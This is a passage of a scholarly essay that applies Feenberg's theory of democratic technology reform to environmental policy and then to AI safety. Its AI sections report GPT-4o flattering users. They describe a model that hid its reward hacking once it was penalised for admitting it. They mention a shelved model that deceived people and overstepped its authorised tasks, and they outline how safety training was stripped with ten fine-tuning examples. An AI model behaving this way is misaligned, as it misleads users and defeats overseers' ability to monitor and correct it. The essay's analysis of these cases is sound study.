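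### Veak and the world market

Tyler Veak criticised Feenberg from the left in 2000. He argued that Feenberg concentrates on local struggles over particular technologies and overlooks the world market, which absorbs whatever those struggles achieve. Veak thought business had already turned environmentalism into a marketing ploy and would soon commercialise the whole Internet.

Feenberg answered in the same journal that nobody has to choose between criticising capitalism and criticising technology. He did not expect the local struggles to bring about a world revolution, and he thought capitalism would survive them just as it had survived the women's movement. He was concerned with whether ordinary people could still act at all in a society run by experts. But he thought that capitalism, which could learn to live without racism or sexism, could not exist without modern technology, so any major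 change in technology would raise questions about who runs the economy.

This is a good answer to the charge that local reform is pointless, but Veak's predictions about the Internet have held up rather well. He had compared it with the electricity industry, where utilities designed their systems around the need to keep expensive generators running. Feenberg replied that the Internet had no such constraint and pointed to the new communities forming on web portals. Yet in *Critical Constructivism* he writes that a few corporations have colonised the Internet and made much of it a propaganda apparatus.

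Exhaust standards have lasted better than the openness of the early Internet, perhaps because they bind every company that wants to sell cars in the country. A carmaker that obeys them does not lose business to a competitor that ignores them, unless the competitor cheats. No comparable law protected the Internet's openness.

### Which demands deserve to win

In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, the political philosopher Gerald Doppelt objects that Feenberg has no standard for judging demands. Suppose workers win a safer machine and, as a result, other people whom nobody consulted lose their jobs. The workers have gained some power over technology, but the change is not obviously democratic.

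Doppelt compares two of Feenberg's examples. Disabled Americans who campaigned for ramps gained the same access to public life as other citizens. Users of Minitel, a French computer network, turned an information service into a way of sending messages, but Doppelt regards them as customers who got a product they liked better. He would ask whether a change makes people more equal as citizens. He also points out that companies defend their designs on grounds of property rights as well as efficiency, so proof that another design would work does not oblige the owner to adopt it.

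In his reply, published with Doppelt's essay, Feenberg relies on a tradition that values the development of human capacities. Universal education and the democratic revolutions showed what people were capable of, and later demands can be compared with these achievements. He thinks this comparison is enough to rule out racist movements, although hard cases still need judgement. On property, he says businesses rarely claim an absolute right to do as they like. They usually argue that leaving owners free makes everyone better off, which brings the dispute back to efficiency.

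None of this helps much with vaccines. Parents who refuse them also say they are defending their children's health, a goal compatible with the tradition Feenberg invokes. Their mistake is about what vaccines do. For factual questions, Feenberg offered McCarthy a different test, which treats science as a craft like plumbing. Plumbers can tell whether another plumber has done the job properly, and scientists can do the same for each other. People have reason to trust work that passes this check, but they should be careful when somebody stands to make money from the answer.

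The craft test is sensible, but Flint shows that it also requires independent experts. The officials who told residents for more than a year that their water was safe were professionals too, so without independent experts, people applying the test would have trusted those officials. Residents learned the truth because other professionals, who did not answer to the officials, tested the same water.

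### Harms that nobody feels

In *Technical politics*, Kirkpatrick (2020) is a mostly sympathetic critic of Feenberg. He thinks Feenberg associates domination too closely with designs that put efficiency above everything else, as the assembly line did. In his view, a purely functional machine may do a lot of good, and a pleasant app may confine its users to a narrow way of living. He also thinks Feenberg's eagerness to identify hopeful developments leads him to turn to politics too early, leaving questions unanswered.

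The app is a problem for the first stage of the model, because people who enjoy a product are unlikely to form a public against it. Feenberg partly answers this in his reply to Doppelt, where he says that health professionals and other experts can sometimes identify a harm that the people affected have not noticed. The experts then raise the alarm, and the public has to trust them at first.

Population raises a different problem. *Democratic Technology, Population, and Environmental Change* (Light, 2006) begins with T. C. Boyle's novel *A Friend of the Earth*, set in 2025 in an America of floods and droughts. Its elderly hero looks after some of the last hyenas and warthogs. Suburbs are still spreading, and people born in rich countries can expect to live longer than ever.

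In the formula that Commoner and Ehrlich argued over, the number of people stops mattering only if the technology factor falls to zero. Engineers might achieve this for carbon dioxide. A car charged from solar panels emits none as it runs, so a million such cars emit no more than one. Engineers cannot do the same for land, because every house takes up some, however well it is designed. Feenberg's case for redesign over population control is therefore much stronger for the climate than for the hyenas.

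### Climate policy as a test

Nobody can see or smell carbon dioxide, so experts had to raise the alarm about climate change. Feenberg acknowledges that the climate movement depends on science to an unprecedented extent.

In his 2003 lecture, Feenberg expected politicians who were trying to dismantle environmental rules to fail because the consequences would make "an obvious mockery of their claims". He thought that a technological revolution was already under way and that engineers would absorb environmental values as they had absorbed boiler safety.

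He was broadly right about that offensive, but not about the reason. Federal courts struck down the Bush administration's exemption for old power plants in 2006 and its mercury rule in 2008, before voters could have noticed many consequences. In 2007, Massachusetts and its allies won a Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA found that these gases endanger public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* became the basis for limits on carbon dioxide from cars. It is a clear example of a bridging concept because it used a phrase about health to connect a lawsuit to a technical limit in grams per mile.

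Feenberg's later statements are much gloomier. In *Critical Constructivism* he writes that the fossil fuel industry is so powerful that scientific evidence has not yet ended its control of the energy system. In 2023 he told McCarthy that a gradual switch to renewables might have been enough if it had begun in earnest in the 1980s or 1990s, but that it was now too slow and too late. He put much of the blame on investors, who give almost no weight to the future.

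Falling prices give some reason to be more hopeful. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down from about 42 cents in 2010. That was 41 per cent less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. The research group Ember found that solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and nearly 9 per cent in the first half of 2025. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025.

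Even so, the Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38 billion tonnes in 2025. New technology makes up a much larger share of sales than of the equipment in use. At the end of 2024, only about one in twenty-five cars on the world's roads was electric, and a new petrol car may run for fifteen years or more. Feenberg seems to have underestimated the technology but correctly anticipated the delay.

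It is less clear how much of the progress is due to public protest. The German environmental movement helped win the subsidies that created an early market for solar panels. But China now makes most of the panels, and nearly two-thirds of the electric cars sold in 2024 were sold there. The Chinese government backed both industries for its own reasons, such as increasing exports and reducing dependence on imported oil. Governments have therefore driven much of the redesign that Feenberg expects protest to bring about.

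The United States has meanwhile dropped policies that favoured cleaner cars. Its tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025, and their share of new car sales fell from about 10 per cent in the third quarter of that year to about 6 per cent in the fourth. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. It argued that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. Within days, health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

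The EPA left the limits on smog-forming exhaust in place. Feenberg could fairly cite this as support for his idea of the technological unconscious, because engineers have been building cars to meet the surviving standards for fifty years. There is also a legal explanation, since Congress named those pollutants in the Clean Air Act and did not name carbon dioxide in the same way.

Feenberg's reason for expecting deregulation to fail does not apply to climate change. If a city relaxed its smog rules, people could be coughing by the next summer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the repeal eventually added 10 billion tonnes, the extra warming would be about 0.005°C, too little for any voter to notice or trace to a decision in Washington. The officials responsible would have left office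 long before the damage embarrassed them, so opponents of the repeal have to rely on the courts, a later government or cheaper batteries.

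## Applying the environmental model to AI design and safety

The comparison between environmentalism and AI safety comes mostly from campaigners and journalists. Feenberg has written at length about the Internet, surveillance and the power of online platforms, but only briefly about AI. He says little about the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most, which is that a system could escape its developers' control.

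### Feenberg on algorithms and AI

In *Tecnologia, ragione ed esperienza*, Mutchinick (2020) asked Feenberg what dangers to expect from AI. Feenberg replied that he was extremely sceptical of the excitement. He did not expect machines to overtake human intelligence, but he feared that people would give up their initiative and leave things to systems that do the job badly. His example was education, where technologists had promised since the 1950s to replace teachers with computers, without success. The idea kept coming back because it offered savings and gave managers more control.

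Part of this answer is out of date, because AI systems are now good at much of the work he expected computers to do badly, including programming and mathematics. But the worry about initiative applies to capable systems too, and it may grow as they improve, because people have less reason to check a machine that is usually right.

In *Questioning Algorithms*, Feenberg (2022) traces factory automation back to the Jacquard loom and extends his criticism of such automation to the computers that managers brought into offices, schools and government after the Second World War. He thinks a socialist society would design automated systems so that workers and the surrounding community controlled them from below.

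Feenberg comes closest to connecting digital technology with environmentalism in his conversation with Mutchinick. He warns that propaganda based on "big data" could leave the public unable to play any independent part in politics. Society would then be unable to correct its own mistakes and would be heading for catastrophe. He gives the environmental movement as an example of the correction needed. Unlike a boiler, an AI system that answers people's questions and writes much of what they read might affect the judgement of those who complain about it.

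Campaigners have drawn more practical lessons. Waging Nonviolence (2025) recalls that the climate movement spent decades organising before Greta Thunberg's 2018 school strike spread to millions of students. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with tying a distant danger to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The climate and AI campaigns also share some people. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to start Pull the Plug, which organised a London protest with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Others, including Leicht in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, think a mass movement is a mistake.

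### Technical codes in AI

Feenberg uses "technical code" to mean specific standards and, in the 2022 interview, also broad principles such as deskilling, which shapes a whole range of machines. AI has something like both. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company could have chosen a different goal, such as systems that make their users more skilled, so the definition fits Feenberg's account of deskilling fairly well.

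Training objectives contain narrower choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance from the original model)

where r is the predicted preference for answer y to question x, and β sets how far the chatbot may drift from where it started. Nothing in the formula settles who should do the comparing, or whether they should prefer a pleasant answer to a true one.

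OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it updated its GPT-4o model partly by rewarding answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. Users in small trials had seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt something was off. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. The complaints led to a new specification in about a week, far faster than complaints about car exhaust did. But the trial users' reaction supports Kirkpatrick's worry about pleasant apps, since the people most exposed to the fault had seemed to enjoy it.

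Legislators write such codes too. A Californian law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. No technical argument favours three hours over two. In twenty years, engineers may treat the three-hour interval as an ordinary feature of chatbots.

These examples all concern products that already exist. Evgeny Morozov, writing in Boston Review (2024), complains that most proposals to democratise AI deal only with how people use it. He asks why computing should be confined to reproducing bureaucratic ways of thinking. Feenberg's former student Darryl Cressman makes a related point in *Critique, technology, and innovation* (Penttilä and Cressman, 2025). His students are sure that AI will change their lives and that they cannot affect it, which he considers a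 form of determinism. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, also cites Feenberg against determinism. Cressman wants more research on what prevents the public from influencing design. One obvious barrier in AI is the cost of training an advanced model, which only a few companies and governments can afford.

### What safety training costs

Researchers have their own version of trade-off theory, which they call the *alignment tax* or, for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, the *safety tax*. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it precisely. Let R₀ be a model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and R₁ its score afterwards. Then

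safety tax = R₀ − R₁ if the score falls, and zero otherwise.

A model that drops from 80 to 72 pays a tax of eight points, and one that rises to 81 pays nothing.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured the effect by training models in two steps. Reasoning training came first and made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety training then restored their refusals but significantly lowered their accuracy across three reasoning benchmarks. Training on examples of direct refusal improved safety more than training on examples that reasoned toward a safe answer, but it also lowered reasoning accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only when models are trained in this order. Feenberg would recognise this condition as the economists' "all else being equal".

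He might also object to the name. In this experiment, reasoning training had damaged safety first, so one could equally speak of a "reasoning tax" on safety. Researchers who use the capable but unsafe model as their baseline have already decided to treat capability as the product and safety as a burden on it. A carmaker would make the same choice by using a car without a catalytic converter as the baseline.

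Later methods made models safer with less loss of reasoning ability. STAR-1, a 2025 project, trained reasoning models on only 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples. It reported an average improvement of 40 per cent on safety tests and an average loss of 1.1 per cent on reasoning. In the same year, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman restricted how much safety training could change a reasoning model. They found that this made models about as safe as full retraining did, without harming their reasoning. Their method leaves each large table of the model's numbers, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B × A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of width eight hold about 66,000 in total. Because the training adjusts so few numbers, it is less likely to disturb the model's mathematical ability.

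*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as shorter reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. These projects used different models and tests, so their results do not show a clear trend. *SAVeR$^2$*, from November 2026, proposes another method to avoid the safety tax, which suggests researchers do not consider the problem solved.

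The same thing had happened in 2022, when OpenAI found that training on human preferences lowered its models' scores on some public benchmarks, and that mixing in some of the original training removed most of the loss. The loss then returned with reasoning models. If each new way of making models more capable brings back a loss that takes a year or two to remove, a company racing to release the newest model will keep facing that loss at its largest. In that case, Feenberg's argument about the long run is true but doesn't help that company much.

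The 2022 work also contains the best AI example of a concretization, a design that meets several demands at once. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Safety researchers had helped develop the training technique, which became a foundation of commercial chatbots. Anyone who thinks AI is developing too fast will see a drawback in that success.

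Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Deception is harder to remove. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. When they penalised such statements, the model learned to leave them out and went on cheating. The researchers advised developers not to train a model's reasoning to look good, even if this meant accepting a somewhat worse product, and called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". The concealment resulted from a well-meant correction, unlike Volkswagen's deception, which its engineers designed deliberately.

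The public may be willing to accept slower AI development in return for safety. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

### What moved the design

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, follows Feenberg's model most closely. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. More families sued, regulators began asking questions, and in the autumn of 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It did so because it had not found a version that was safe enough for them, so it was restricting the product more than redesigning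 it. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had other troubles besides the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy does not show what the age limit cost.

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. The scandal led the European Union to ban "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). The amendment containing the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

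Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready. In Feenberg's terms, legislators had accepted the demand but experts had not finished translating it. The difference in who was harmed probably mattered too, because a woman who finds a fake nude photograph of herself knows what has happened and whom to blame, while an applicant rejected by software usually never learns why. Rejected applicants are therefore unlikely to form a public.

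AI data centres have become a target of environmental protest. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $98 billion worth of projects that communities had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. In August of that year, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer pursued the project outside the city and switched to air cooling, which needs far less water but more electricity. The protest therefore changed the data centre's design, but it had no effect on what the AI systems inside would do. Blocking enough data centres could slow AI development, but that would not by itself make chatbots safer.

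OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model without public involvement, and users could hardly have protested against a model they had never seen. OpenAI said it shelved the model because it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

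Feenberg writes that relying only on designers' ethics is no solution, because their employers set the criteria they work to. The shelved model is evidence that designers can sometimes stop a product anyway, before it hurts anyone outside the company. But the operational autonomy that let OpenAI hold the model back would also let it lower the standard next time. Californian legislators partly addressed this in 2025 by requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but they let the companies choose their own thresholds.

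### Acting before the harm

The tests at OpenAI allowed people to intervene before the fact, which Feenberg's publics generally cannot do. He told McCarthy that most interventions will come after the fact, because only then do people care enough to have an opinion. Waging Nonviolence warns that by the time AI's risks are fully visible, it may be too late to act. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent a career on climate change, says that some AI risks may move much faster than the climate does, leaving less time to learn from mistakes.

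A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies as a carmaker can recall a faulty car. Safety training is also easy to remove. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of it from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A driver who removes a catalytic converter adds the pollution of one car, but someone who removes the safeguards from an openly published model can give the result to everyone.

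Environmentalists have sometimes won before anyone had demonstrated harm. From the late 1990s until 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, largely because of public opposition. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* argues that sudden "trigger events" were crucial to that success, but that similar campaigns probably would not stop AI companies, which care less about short-term profit than biotech firms did. The case is also an awkward model for AI campaigners because major scientific reviews have since found the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. A harm that protesters have already suffered is at least some evidence that they are right, and a movement that acts before any harm occurs needs other evidence.

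Pull the Plug calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should be developed. An assembly can hear experts before a product is released, when protesters would not yet have any harm to cite. Feenberg has doubts about such institutions, partly because of how long technical work takes, but these doubts seem weaker for a technology that changes within months and may do irreversible harm.

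### Industry or the bomb

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement resembles the politics of survival that Feenberg criticised in Ehrlich and the atomic scientists. His criticism may apply more strongly here, because the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Strict rules to prevent extinction could protect such companies from smaller competitors. Their possible gain is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but it does not make the danger less likely.

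Feenberg's case for redesign covers industry but not nuclear weapons, so its relevance to AI depends on which of the two AI resembles more.

Most AI in use today resembles industry in that it consists of many products with different faults, and developers can often fix a fault without destroying the product. An image generator that refuses to undress people can still make other images, and GPT-4o was no less useful after it stopped flattering people. Workers, parents and neighbours want different things from these systems, just as Commoner said different groups had different interests in pollution, and appealing to the survival of the species would not settle their disagreements.

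The comparison with the bomb becomes stronger as AI systems become more capable. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can use largely the same skill to help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. If the danger lies in a general ability to plan and act, a developer who removes it also removes much of what customers are paying for. But unlike the bomb, AI has everyday uses, which give far more people a reason to resist a ban and give companies a reason to look for a safe design.

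Feenberg's evidence for underdetermination comes from machines like bicycles and boilers, for which engineers did find workable alternatives, so it cannot show in advance which of these readings is correct. If researchers learn to build systems that surpass people at most tasks and reliably stay under control, the public will be able to demand such systems. If they do not, protesters can only ask companies to stop, and the politics of AI will resemble arms control more than exhaust standards.

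Commoner's own campaign against nuclear tests shows that public pressure can reduce a technology's harms without stopping its development. In 1958 a group he had helped to found in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth, and scientists found in them rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element from fallout. Nobody could see or feel it, but parents understood the danger once it was found in children's teeth. The campaign helped to build support for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Testing continued underground, and the world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. AI campaigners could similarly win safer chatbots for children and cleaner data centres while companies go on building systems that nobody knows how to control.
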